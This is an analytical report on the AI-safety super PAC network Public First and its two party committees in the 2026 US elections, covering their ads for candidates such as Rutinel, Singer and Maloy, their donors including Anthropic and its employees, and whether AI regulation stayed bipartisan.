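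Latino Victory Fund, which works to elect Latinos, endorsed Rutinel in October 2025 but did not advertise for him until June 2026. It then reported spending $1 million on advertisements for him and another $1 million on advertisements against his opponent, Shannon Bird. Public First Action had given the fund $2 million, but neither group disclosed this before the 30 June primary, and the fund did not have to report the gift until July. The gift became public the day after Rutinel won.

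This was legal, as Transformer points out, but voters did not know that a group concerned with AI was behind the campaign. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, confirmed the payments but said that the network "did not pay for any particular expenditures" and that Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements itself. That may be accurate, but the fund spent the same amount on this race as it had received from Public First Action, so it is hard to believe that nobody at the nonprofit knew where the money would go.

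There are less suspicious reasons for using another group. Shanna Ports of the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, told Transformer that a group like Latino Victory Fund may be better at getting people to vote. About 40% of the district's residents are Latino, and the endorsement came long before the money. But Ports also said the timing resembled other methods of hiding a donor's identity until after an election.

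Democratic leaders had given the network another reason to avoid attention. Transformer, citing the *New York Times*, reports that House Majority PAC, the super PAC tied to the party's House leadership, had discouraged AI groups from spending in the race. The district would be important in November, and a nominee backed by AI money would have been easier to attack.

The network was more open about supporting Wiener. It also paid through another committee, funded by the investor Garry Tan and other technology figures, but the public knew about it well before election day. This shows that Public First could use an allied group without hiding its role, which makes the secrecy in Colorado harder to excuse.

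The $2 million probably did not decide the primary. According to *Manny Rutinel wins Democratic primary for Colorado House seat* (Downs, 2026), Rutinel led 60.6% to 34.6% when the Associated Press called the race. He had been the favourite on the prediction market Kalshi since December. Other AI money supported him too. You Can Push Back, the super PAC that had also supported Bores, spent more than $976,000 on him, and people who worked at AI companies gave his campaign over $250,000.

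The committee's money against Evans probably mattered even less. Super PACs had spent $18.9 million on the general election by 20 October (Colorado Newsline's *Millions from Musk, Super-PACS in Colorado 8th District Race* (2026)), about 30 times what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent there. Most of the $18.9 million came from the two parties' House groups. Citation Needed's October total included no money against Evans, so the committee seems to have started spending there late, after voters had seen months of advertising.

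Rutinel won, and the network gained a new member of Congress who knows AI policy well. But Republicans could fairly complain that Stewart told them AI rules were not a partisan cause while the network he co-founded was spending money to unseat one of their incumbents in a year when control of the House was at stake.

### Scott Singer in Florida

In Florida, Defending Our Values PAC spent $1.6 million to help Scott Singer, the former mayor of Boca Raton, mainly against other Republicans. It had already spent $1.54 million by 5 August, almost two weeks before the primary, according to a filing it made that day. It divided that money fairly evenly between supporting Singer and opposing Dan Franzese, one of his rivals for the nomination. Singer became the Republican candidate against the Democratic congressman Jared Moskowitz, but no more than about $59,000 can have gone to that race.

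Singer won the primary with 31.4% of the vote, ahead of George Moraitis with 27.4% and Franzese with 25.6%, according to the Florida Division of Elections' *2026 Primary Election* (2026). Singer beat Moraitis by 1,512 votes. Only 37,885 people voted, so the committee had spent about $41 per vote cast. Florida has no runoffs, so Singer didn't need a majority to win.

This contest is the strongest evidence among the Republican races that the network changed a result, because Singer's margin was small and the spending was very large for so few voters. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people who turned against Franzese could have gone to Moraitis instead of Singer.

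WLRN's *Democrat Rep. Jared Moskowitz wins newly created 25th district* (2026) reports that Moskowitz beat Singer comfortably in November, in a district that Trump had carried by 54% to 45% two years earlier. Each party spent nearly $25 million there. Leading the Future's Democratic committee had supported Moskowitz, so the two networks ended up backing opposing candidates, although they had spent most of their effort at different stages. Even with a friendly nominee, Public First had little control over the general election.

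### Why some of the Republicans had thin records on AI

Bores, Wiener and Rutinel had all written or sponsored major AI bills, but several of the Republicans had done nothing comparable. Singer had been a mayor, and his campaign focused on lower taxes, less government spending and support for the police, according to the Hindustan Times profile *Scott Singer*. He also promised to reduce regulatory barriers for business. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether the committee was building Republican support for AI safety or just looking for Republicans it could help to win.

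Alexandra Mealer, who ran in Texas's 9th District, is a more awkward case than Singer because she had stated her position on AI regulation. She told the Texas Tribune that she supported "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws that place undue burdens on AI, whereas Public First opposes preemption without stronger federal rules. The committee had spent about $234,000 on Mealer by mid-March and later spent another $670,000.

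Both networks supported Kevin Hern of Oklahoma. Defending Our Values PAC spent $808,341 on his Senate campaign and Leading the Future's Republican committee spent $473,518, according to Transformer. Since the two groups disagree about preemption, his votes may disappoint at least one of them. They may have backed him simply because they expected him to win and wanted access to a senator.

The network's closest thing to a reply is Stewart's statement that the committee interviewed Maloy about AI before endorsing her, as it would any candidate. That answers the charge that the committee ignored the subject, but outsiders cannot judge how demanding the interviews were without knowing what the candidates said. The requirement Carson has stated publicly, that candidates support a democratic debate about AI, is also easy to meet.

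Carson also told CNBC that if Congress adopts a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". A Republican like Mealer who wants one national law could therefore be an ally, provided the law is strong enough. Trump's framework calls for a "minimally burdensome" standard, and it is unclear whether Mealer and Carson would agree on what that allows.

A better defence is that the committee chose open primaries, where little-known candidates have rarely had a chance to vote on AI. If it had insisted on a record, it would have had to spend on incumbents, many of whom were already safe. The Democratic committee could more easily find newcomers with a record because Democratic legislatures had been passing AI laws.

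Leading the Future has the same problem on a larger scale. NDTV Profit notes that the group backed many candidates in safe seats who had done little on AI. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds in Florida, who then supported the kind of state rules that its donors oppose. Public First had also advertised for Donalds, and his position turned out to be closer to its own.

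## What did the advertisements tell voters of each party?

Several of the Republicans Public First backed had little record on AI to advertise, and the network sometimes chose another subject even for those who did. The Los Angeles Times reported in June 2026 that both AI networks had mostly avoided mentioning AI in their advertisements. But in a few places Public First argued openly for rules on AI, to Republicans as well as Democrats, and in others it talked about children's safety or competition with China.

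The table sorts some of the network's 2026 advertisements by subject. It can't show how common each kind was. Tech Oversight Project, which collects such advertisements in its online library *AI Super PACs* (2026), says it cannot catalogue every digital one. The sponsors' FEC reports list the advertisements' costs but not their scripts.

| Subject | Who benefited | Sponsor | When and where | Main claim |
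|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safeguards | Josh Gottheimer (D) | Public First Action | February, New Jersey | Congress should let states protect people from AI scams |
| AI safeguards | Alex Bores (D) | Jobs and Democracy PAC | By June, Manhattan | He wrote a law that puts safeguards on AI |
| AI safeguards | Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody, Byron Donalds (R) | Public First Action | July; members from Missouri, Arkansas and Florida | They back guardrails for AI |
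| Related concern | Marsha Blackburn (R) | Public First Action | February, Tennessee | Her bills would protect children online and set national AI rules |
| Related concern | Pete Ricketts (R) | Defending Our Values PAC | February, Nebraska | He would keep AI chips from China |
| Neither | Celeste Maloy (R) | Defending Our Values PAC | By June, Utah | Trump vouches for her |
| Neither | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Defending Our Values PAC | By May, Texas | Supportive of Trump |
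| Neither | Colin Allred (D) | Jobs and Democracy PAC | By May, Texas | Critical of Trump |

### Safeguards on AI

Public First Action began advertising in northern New Jersey on 23 February. According to The New York Times' *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (2026), the advertisement opened with AI-generated pictures of women smiling on social media. It asked viewers to tell their representative, Josh Gottheimer, to vote against a bill that would stop states from protecting people against AI scams. Gottheimer co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission with Valerie Foushee. Telecomlive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz*, a partial reprint, quotes the claim that Gottheimer could make sure "AI serves us, not the other way around".

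This argument against preemption was meant for people who had never heard the word. A state law against scams was a good example because nearly everyone would want to keep it, although such a law has little to do with the most advanced models.

In Manhattan, Jobs and Democracy PAC's message was closer to the network's main concern, AI regulation. It told Democrats that Bores, a computer engineer, had seen how dangerous unregulated AI could be and so had written the RAISE Act to "put real safeguards on A.I. and hold big tech accountable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times.

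Bores was also the easiest candidate to advertise in this way, because Leading the Future had already made his law an issue in the race. An early advertisement against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. By June, Leading the Future was mainly attacking his trustworthiness. In an advertisement about one of his past backers, it asked whether that was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids". By then, both networks were treating AI safety as something Manhattan Democrats wanted.

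Public First Action made its largest known appeal to Republicans on 17 July, when it launched more than $7 million of advertising for Hawley, Cotton, Moody and Donalds. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* that the purpose was to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. Few of the network's other campaigns had the stated aim of changing voters' minds about AI.

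Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) quotes Stewart as arguing for the campaign on the grounds that the people running AI companies had "spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail is an attack on innovation" and that "Republicans know better". The group planned to run more advertisements over the next month for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter controls on semiconductors and sensitive technology, and to support members who had worked to keep preemption out of the defence bill.

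When the network talked about AI directly, it told voters of both parties much the same thing. Stewart's argument, like the one in New Jersey, was that AI companies put their own interests first, and both campaigns supported politicians who might resist preemption.

### Children and China

Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the network described its first advertisements as promoting Blackburn's work on children's online safety and Ricketts's support for export controls on AI chips.

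Blackburn's advertisement connected child safety fairly directly to rules for AI companies, because it also promoted her TRUMP America AI Act. That bill would give AI developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. But her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* also promises that companies could innovate "without cumbersome regulation", and the bill's full title includes "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". A Tennessee parent who liked the advertisement could have ended up supporting stricter duties for developers, fewer state AI laws, or both.

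The Ricketts advertisement was about chip controls, which Public First does want but which do not address how American companies build and test AI at home. *Ricketts Highlights Efforts to Pass Year-round E15, Combat Communist China* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) includes a June interview on Fox Business in which he promoted two chip bills and warned that if "we do things that hamper that innovation, we're going to lose" to China. His warning resembles the industry's usual argument against state AI laws.

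Leading the Future had already invoked competition with China for the opposite purpose. In December 2025, its Republican committee, American Mission, advertised in Texas for Chris Gober, a lawyer running for the House. Hadas Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the advertisement praised him for "promoting American technology investment" in the race against China. A Nebraskan who worried about China after seeing the Ricketts advertisement could support chip controls and still agree with Leading the Future about everything else.

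### Trump instead of AI

In Utah, Defending Our Values PAC told Republicans that Trump had "said it best" about Celeste Maloy, who "will never let you down". The Los Angeles Times cites this as an example of text so generic that an AI might have written it. The network gave the newspaper a different reason for backing Maloy, calling her "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation. Stewart told Deseret News that his concerns about AI were privacy, protecting children and testing models before release. An advertisement for Maloy could have addressed any of these.

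In Texas, the network's Defending Our Values PAC ran an advertisement for De La Cruz that supported Trump, while its Jobs and Democracy PAC ran one for Allred that criticized him. Neither advertisement mentioned AI. These findings come from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation of more than 300 online video campaigns.

Leading the Future did the same. Koltai found that American Mission had called Gober a "MAGA warrior", while Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic committee, praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA". In Utah, Public First was therefore advertising with Trump's praise although it wanted stronger AI rules than he did, while Leading the Future, which was closer to him on AI, was advertising against his movement. Voters who inferred the networks' views on AI from these two advertisements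 would probably have been wrong about both.

It is harder to tell what the Foushee advertisement in North Carolina told voters. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $280,000 on a television advertisement for her by 27 February, according to *The Road to Victory in NC-04 Runs Through Western Wake County* (Pellegrini de Paur and Bohl, 2026). Pellegrini de Paur and Bohl suggest that the PAC spent the money because of her seat on the AI commission, but the advertisement may have given voters a different reason to support her.

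Dayen (2026) describes the "red box" on Valerie Foushee's website. Campaigns use red boxes to pass messages to super PACs legally, by posting them where anyone can read them. Foushee's campaign wanted Democrats to see on television that she was fighting the Trump administration's "attack on democracy" and "can't be bought". If Jobs and Democracy PAC followed this request closely, its advertisement was much like the one for Allred.

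Voters in the district still heard about AI from Foushee's opponent, Nida Allam. She raised it in her closing advertisement, which her campaign scheduled to air three times during a basketball game between Duke and North Carolina State, according to NOTUS's *Iran Is the Closing Message in a Contested Democratic Primary*. She had been attacking Foushee all week over money from the AI industry. A data centre had been proposed in the district, near the town of Apex, and hundreds of residents had signed a letter asking candidates to refuse the industry's super PAC money. At a press conference there, Allam said of the name Jobs and Democracy PAC that "they think we can't see right through it, but we do".

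### Why leave out the only issue?

The usual explanation, as with crypto, is that the sponsor's cause is unpopular. Ryan Cooper of *The American Prospect*, quoted in Common Dreams, applied it to Leading the Future and cited an NBC News poll in which 56% of people viewed AI negatively. The explanation fits Public First less well, because large majorities in both parties tell pollsters they want rules for AI.

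Foushee's race suggests one way it could still apply. Voters who want AI rules may dislike hearing about them from a group funded by an AI company, and mentioning AI in an ad encourages them to ask who is paying for it. Leaving AI out of the ads did not help much if Allam was going to tell voters who paid for them anyway.

A more important reason is probably that people can agree with a policy without basing their vote on it. Lenz found that voters usually choose a candidate for other reasons, and Axios judged in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. A super PAC trying to win a Republican primary will usually do better by advertising Trump's praise than a bill on testing AI systems. Openly supporting AI rules could also have put Maloy at odds with Trump and hurt her against a challenger on her right.

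The network may also not have needed voters to notice AI, just as Fairshake didn't need them to notice crypto. Molly White, who runs Citation Needed, told NPR that these super PACs mainly want to send a message to other candidates, and that the winning side will use its victories as a threat.

The ads' content also seems to depend on the type of sponsor. All three of Public First Action's campaigns in the table concerned AI or child safety, while three of the super PACs' five campaigns mentioned neither. Anthropic's ban on using its gift to influence elections would encourage this difference, and *Anthropic is donating another $20 million to Public First Action* (Anthropic, 2026) extends the ban to its second gift. Under the ban, the money could pay for an ad praising Hawley's stand on AI but not for one repeating Trump's endorsement of Maloy.

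### Several reasons for one policy, or seats without support?

Giving people different reasons for the same policy is not dishonest. A law requiring companies to test their models before release could protect children from a harmful chatbot and make it harder for terrorists to get help with a weapon. A Democrat who distrusts large companies and a Republican who worries about national security could both support it for good reasons. An advertisement should be judged on whether the policy would have the promised effect and whether a viewer who was persuaded would then want the policy.

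The advertisements for Gottheimer and Bores do well on both counts, and so does the July campaign as Public First Action described it. Anyone persuaded by them has a reason to want rules for AI companies. The Blackburn advertisement does fairly well, although her bill left a lot of room for disagreement about state laws. The Ricketts advertisement was honest about chip controls but gave Nebraskans no particular reason to support safety rules at home, and Ricketts was wary of anything that might slow American companies down.

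The advertisements for Maloy, De La Cruz and Allred could win seats, but they gave voters no reason to support AI rules. The opposing messages about Trump may have been sincere, since Stewart is a Republican and Carson a Democrat. But the network was paying for both sides of an argument unrelated to AI regulation.

The Maloy advertisement could even work against the policy. If Trump asks House Republicans to vote for preemption, people who chose Maloy because he vouched for her will probably expect her to vote with him, and she cannot reply that they elected her to regulate AI. But Trump's public praise also makes her harder to call disloyal, which may give her more freedom to disagree with him on one bill. In that case, the advertisement would have helped the policy through Maloy's own views, without changing anyone else's.

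These advertisements help a network that wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, because Republicans who never hear about AI in an advertisement have no reason to connect it with Democrats. Bores's campaign carried more of the risk that Merkley and Stecula found with climate change, because it made him, a Democrat, nationally famous for AI safety.

The July campaign was the best response to that danger because it showed Republicans that politicians they already trusted supported guardrails. If Zaller is right about how people form opinions, messages like this are the most likely to persuade them. Part of the $15 million was for polling conservatives about AI. If the group asked the same questions before and after the advertisements, the polls could show whether opinion changed.

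Public First Action had spent the summer telling Republicans that AI safeguards were their cause too, but Public First could not control what other supporters of regulation did. In late October, a Democratic super PAC called Tomorrow Together started spending $2.5 million on advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Ashley Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). Whatever the advertisements were about, Republican senators could now see another group that wanted AI regulation trying to defeat two of their colleagues.

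## Who paid for the network, and does that undercut its claim to be bipartisan?

Public First is harder for Republicans to judge than Tomorrow Together, which was openly Democratic, because a single nonprofit that does not name its donors supplied most of the money for both its Democratic and Republican super PACs. Anthropic is the nonprofit's only publicly known donor. It gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on the condition that nobody use the money to influence elections. Most of the people who gave directly to the super PACs work on AI, and nearly four-fifths of their money came from Anthropic employees.

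### How much the network raised

In November 2025, Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that AI safety activists, donors loosely tied to the effective altruism movement and Anthropic employees of all ranks had for some time been discussing a counterweight to Leading the Future. Carson said he was talking to wealthy people across the industry, including some at OpenAI, and hoped eventually to match Leading the Future's $100 million. The *Times* expected Anthropic's executives and employees to donate, but not the company itself.

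Less than three months later, the company gave money. The table compares its gifts with the totals the network announced. Carson gave the February figure to the *New York Times*, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, and the April figure to Axios. The April figure is for cash in hand, so it leaves out any money the network had already spent.

| Date | The network's own figure | Anthropic's gifts so far |
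|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Goal of $50 million | None |
| February 2026 | Nearly $50 million raised | $20 million |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than $50 million in hand | $20 million |
| 30 June 2026 | More than $80 million raised | $20 million |
| 21 July 2026 | No new total | $40 million |

As of the end of June, Anthropic had given only its initial $20 million, a person familiar with the matter told Axios. Other donors had therefore given more than $60 million, about three-quarters of the total. The network had raised its most recent $20 million over ten days that included Bores's defeat, and the organisers attributed the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favoured regulation.

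Anthropic's second gift would have taken the total past $100 million and the company's share to about 40%. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported in September that the group had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, but it seems to have counted both gifts in Anthropic's share and only the first in the total. Citation Needed calls Anthropic the network's chief funder. Anthropic is the largest known donor, but the other donors combined have probably given more.

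### The condition on Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift on 12 February without mentioning any condition. It said that Public First Action would educate the public about AI and promote safeguards. It complained of the "vast resources" going to political organisations on the other side and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines".

Reporters took this to mean that the company was paying for election campaigns. The headline of Birnbaum's Bloomberg report said that Anthropic had pledged $20 million "to candidates who favor AI safety". Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) wrongly described the recipient as a super PAC. When Jobs and Democracy PAC entered Bores's race a week later, Bloomberg Government described it as "backed by Anthropic".

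The condition became public in April, when an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". Transformer had asked whether the gift complied with the law barring political contributions by government contractors. That law might explain the condition, but the spokesperson did not mention it in the statement Transformer quoted. In July, Anthropic described the restriction more broadly, saying neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local office". A spokesman for the network confirmed that the first gift was restricted, according to a CNBC report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

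Later accounts still differed. In September, Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted Anthropic among the companies and individuals that had together given more than $180 million in an open effort to elect candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published a few days before the election, did report the condition.

The misunderstanding probably helped Public First. Transformer argues that politicians and donors took the network more seriously because they thought a fast-growing AI company was paying for its campaigns and could pay for many more. Once the condition was known, Transformer suggested Public First might be a "paper tiger". The network had plenty of other money, since its two party committees went on to spend $26.4 million. But for two months neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected the reports, and a politician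 who had counted on the company's protection had reason to feel misled.

The condition applies only to Anthropic's money. Public First Action can use that money for polling, staff and issue advertisements, which frees other donors' money for the super PACs. The gift can also raise the amount the group may spend on elections. Transformer explains that tax rules usually keep a 501(c)(4)'s political work below half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend up to about $40 million more on elections without breaking the limit. Any restricted gift would have the same effect, and none of this would violate Anthropic's terms.

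Issue advertisements can also come close to campaigning. The New Jersey advertisement said the state "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" but did not ask viewers to vote for him.

### The donors nobody can name

If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's condition, all of the $24.3 million it had sent the super PACs by the end of September 2026 came from other donors. Those donors had given it more than enough to cover that amount.

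The secrecy affects the Republican committee more than the Democratic one. Defending Our Values PAC raised about 94% of its money directly from the nonprofit, compared with 74% for Jobs and Democracy PAC, which got more from Public First PAC and its named donors. A Republican candidate could reasonably ask Stewart whether the money came from Republicans, Democratic donors or Anthropic shareholders, but nobody outside the network could check his answer.

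Leading the Future discloses more about its election money than Public First does. Its super PAC names all its donors, although its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not, according to Transformer. As of April, Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit Transformer had found passing money to super PACs. Transformer might have been expected to sympathise with Public First, because it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker with close ties to the AI safety movement.

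Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave Public First PAC $500,000. He told Transformer that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard", and it is common. The director of insights at OpenSecrets, which tracks campaign money, told the Los Angeles Times that the group had counted more than $1 billion from undisclosed donors in the 2024 elections. But Public First Action tells each party that its committee is a genuine ally, and each party will want to know who funds the committee before deciding whether to believe that.

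### The donors in the filings

The table lists everyone who had given the super PACs at least $50,000 in total by 30 September 2026. The figures come from Transformer's pages on Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC.

| Donor | Employer | To Public First PAC | To the Democratic committee | To the Republican committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 | – | $5,000 |
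| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | – | – |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | – | – |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | – | – |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | – | – |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | – | – |
| Todor Markov | Meta | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | – | $75,000 | – |

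The restriction on Anthropic's gift does not apply to Amodei's. Public First PAC could use his money for or against any candidate, as Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic says that its employees give as private citizens. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave to Leading the Future personally, while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. The law treats each executive and his company as separate donors, but politicians who know where he works may still associate his gift with the company.

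Public First PAC is tied to neither party, but nearly all the money that Anthropic's employees gave it went to Democrats. Public First's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that the PAC spent $3.36 million between April and June, the quarter in which Amodei and his colleagues gave. According to Axios, it sent $3.3 million of that to Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic super PAC. Existing funds and other donors' gifts could have covered only about $700,000, so at least $2.6 million must have come from people at Anthropic. The PAC had sent the $300,000 to the Republican committee earlier in the year.

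One innocent explanation for the timing is that Bores's primary fell in that quarter. If the industry's main target had been a Republican, the managers might have sent the money to the Republican super PAC instead.

Employees' gifts to candidates also leaned towards Democrats. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 such gifts from Anthropic employees by the end of March, worth more than $880,000. The top recipients were two Democrats, Bores with $186,000 and Scott Wiener with more than $110,000. The employees may have been choosing candidates with the strongest records on AI rather than choosing by party. Anthropic's political action committee, which takes limited contributions from employees, was expected to support candidates of both parties.

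### Do both committees serve Anthropic?

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic asks for regulation to hold back competitors. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports this charge and a second, that Amodei is a hypocrite for warning about AI while making his models more powerful. The first charge rests on the cost of required safety tests, outside evaluations and strong security, which an established company can afford more easily than a new one. If this is Anthropic's motive, Public First's two committees are promoting one company's business strategy to both parties.

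Anthropic answered this when it announced its first gift, saying that effective rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should cover only the companies building the most powerful models. In July it went further and proposed that governments be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

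The exemption for smaller developers addresses part of the charge. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would have no new duties. But a company trying to catch up with Anthropic would become subject to the rules just as it became a serious rival, and Anthropic would by then have years of practice in following them. The rules could therefore help Anthropic even though they also apply to it, if its competitors find them harder to follow.

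Support for the power to block releases is much harder to explain as a business strategy. Anthropic makes some of the most powerful models, so it would be among the first to have one blocked. It also knew how a block could hurt it, since the government had already briefly shut down two of its models over security concerns, according to PYMNTS.

Anthropic's interest and its principles are hardest to separate on export policy. The company wants tighter controls on advanced chips and on "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Both measures would hold back its Chinese rivals. The advertisement for Pete Ricketts was also about chip controls, so the network promoted the most obviously profitable part of Anthropic's programme to Republicans in Nebraska.

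The list of donors gives some evidence against the charge. Woolverton works for Google DeepMind and Markov for Meta, and neither has an obvious reason to help Anthropic beat their own employer. Anthropic's employees do have a financial interest. Campaign Legal Center puts the company's value at close to $1 trillion and says it is moving towards selling shares to the public. But strict rules could delay its products and cost its employees money, so the stake alone doesn't explain why they gave. There is no evidence either way for the unnamed donors.

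### Effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried

A Google DeepMind researcher who gives $250,000 to a network linked to Anthropic probably does so because she worries about AI. Some critics object to this because they see AI safety as the project of a small circle of technology workers and wealthy donors. They doubt that hiring a Democrat and a Republican to speak for it makes it any broader.

Much of that circle overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use their money and effort where they calculate they will do the most good. The movement is strong in the San Francisco Bay Area, and many members went into AI research because they thought AI was unusually important and dangerous. Transformer found that the super PACs' first named donors were linked to the movement or to the Bay Area's AI safety community. Leike, who left OpenAI after complaining that it cared more about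 "shiny products" than safety, is highly influential among effective altruists, according to Transformer.

The movement's best-known donor was once Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, who was convicted of fraud after the company collapsed. His super PAC spent $100,000 supporting Bores's first campaign for the New York State Assembly in 2022. The Los Angeles Times reports that Leading the Future's side brought up Bankman-Fried in the 2026 primary, in an advertisement asking who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

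The advertisement was unfair to Public First, which did not exist in 2022 and has no known connection to Bankman-Fried's money. It was reasonable to question Bores about his own career, though $100,000 from a donor whose fraud had not yet come to light is weak evidence of his judgement on AI. The advertisement also shows how opponents can use the movement's history against it without disputing the RAISE Act, by making voters associate AI safety with a convicted fraudster.

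The best reply to the broader objection is that, even if effective altruists paid for the campaign, other people wanted AI rules before Public First began promoting them. Republican governors had already opposed the moratorium on state laws, and most voters in both parties wanted safety rules. Leike and Markov also gave equally to the two party committees, which suggests that they do not mind which party passes the rules.

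But voters and donors may want different rules. A candidate who accepts the network's help to protect children from chatbots could later find its donors pressing for laws to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI, the risk that worries many effective altruists most. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide for people working in AI politics, says the network believes that AI companies need binding rules because advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that both parties must take responsibility for the issue. Stewart and Carson can help bring in both parties, provided candidates know that the network wants these rules to prevent a catastrophe.

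### Voters, candidates and party leaders

The separate committees were supposed to let politicians in each party accept help without seeming to help the other side. Most voters won't learn that the two committees share a funding source unless a candidate's opponent tells them.

Opponents have mostly complained about the AI industry. Phil Lyman in Utah and Nida Allam in North Carolina both attacked AI money, and Bores's opponents accused him of being beholden to billionaires, as Transformer reports. None of these attacks depended on the network's support for the other party. Splitting the network into two committees therefore seems to work fairly well with voters, but it gives them no reason to trust an AI company's employees.

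Candidates know much more than voters about who is helping them, and the same donor can embarrass Democrats and Republicans for different reasons. A Democrat has to worry that primary voters resent AI companies. A Republican also has to worry that Anthropic has been fighting Trump's administration. The military labelled the company a security risk, and Anthropic took legal action. During that dispute, Defending Our Values PAC used Trump's praise to promote Celeste Maloy. An opponent could have attacked her over the contrast, even if none of Anthropic's money paid for the advertisement.

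Lyman was more suspicious of Stewart, Maloy's former boss and predecessor in Congress. "It makes you wonder if he's still really controlling that seat," he told the Los Angeles Times. Having a familiar Republican in charge may have reassured some people in Utah, but it also gave Maloy's opponent something to attack.

The network's design is hardest to conceal from party leaders and activists, who employ researchers to read the filings and can compare the two committees' records. The pro-Trump activist Loomer, in *Anthropic Cash Fueling “Get-Trump” Candidates And Bankrolling Democrat Polling Machine*, traced money from Anthropic through Public First Action to the Democratic committee and then to Bores, Foushee and Allred. She treated the company's gift as election money and never mentioned that the same nonprofit was also funding a Republican committee.

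She also pointed out that Jobs and Democracy PAC paid a Democratic polling firm $24,000 on the day the firm published a poll favourable to a Democratic Senate candidate. She offered no evidence that the payment was for that poll. But Republican leaders who doubt her story may still worry that other Republicans will believe it, and they would have to answer it if they accepted the network's help.

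Among Democrats, Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the House progressives, said after the November election that the party must protect Americans from "AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Guardrails Alliance wants to make AI-industry money so unpopular that candidates refuse it. If it succeeds, Democrats may turn down Carson's help even when they agree with him about AI rules.

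Shared funding hurts the network's credibility most with these leaders, and mainly that of the Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC. They might accept a Democratic co-founder if Republicans were paying for their half of the network. By the end of September 2026, Transformer's list of donors to the Republican committee included one person who had not also given to either of the other two super PACs, and that person gave $5,000.

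## Did AI regulation stay a cause of both parties through the 2026 elections?

AI regulation mostly kept the support of voters in both parties. In October 2026, most Republicans and most Democrats told pollsters that the government should make sure AI stays under human control. Politicians had moved further apart. Dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies, while Trump spent the autumn arguing that AI companies should regulate themselves.

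Stewart said at the launch that AI "isn't a partisan issue". If that was still true a year later, the gap between the two parties' voters should have been small, closer to the 9 points Gallup found on AI safety rules in 2025 than to the 54-point gap on global warming. Some Republican legislators should have been acting on AI rules, since a federal law needs their votes, and most voters should not yet have seen AI as either party's issue. The number of candidates the network helped elect is a weaker measure, because a super PAC can help candidates win without changing what either party thinks about AI.

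### How many of the winners were Republicans?

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, and ten of them won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won, with two races undecided at the time of the count. Many of its candidates ran in safe seats, so its higher win rate is weak evidence that it campaigned better.

NDTV Profit does not divide the ten winners by party, but other records show that between two and six were Republicans. Valerie Foushee, Manny Rutinel, Scott Wiener and Bob Brooks of Pennsylvania are Democrats, which leaves at most six Republicans. The party committees' filings and the money for Rutinel's and Wiener's supporters account for 15 of the 17 candidates, seven Democrats and eight Republicans. One of those Democrats, Alex Bores, lost his primary. Even if the other six won, and the two remaining candidates were also Democrats who won, at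 least two of the ten winners would be Republicans.

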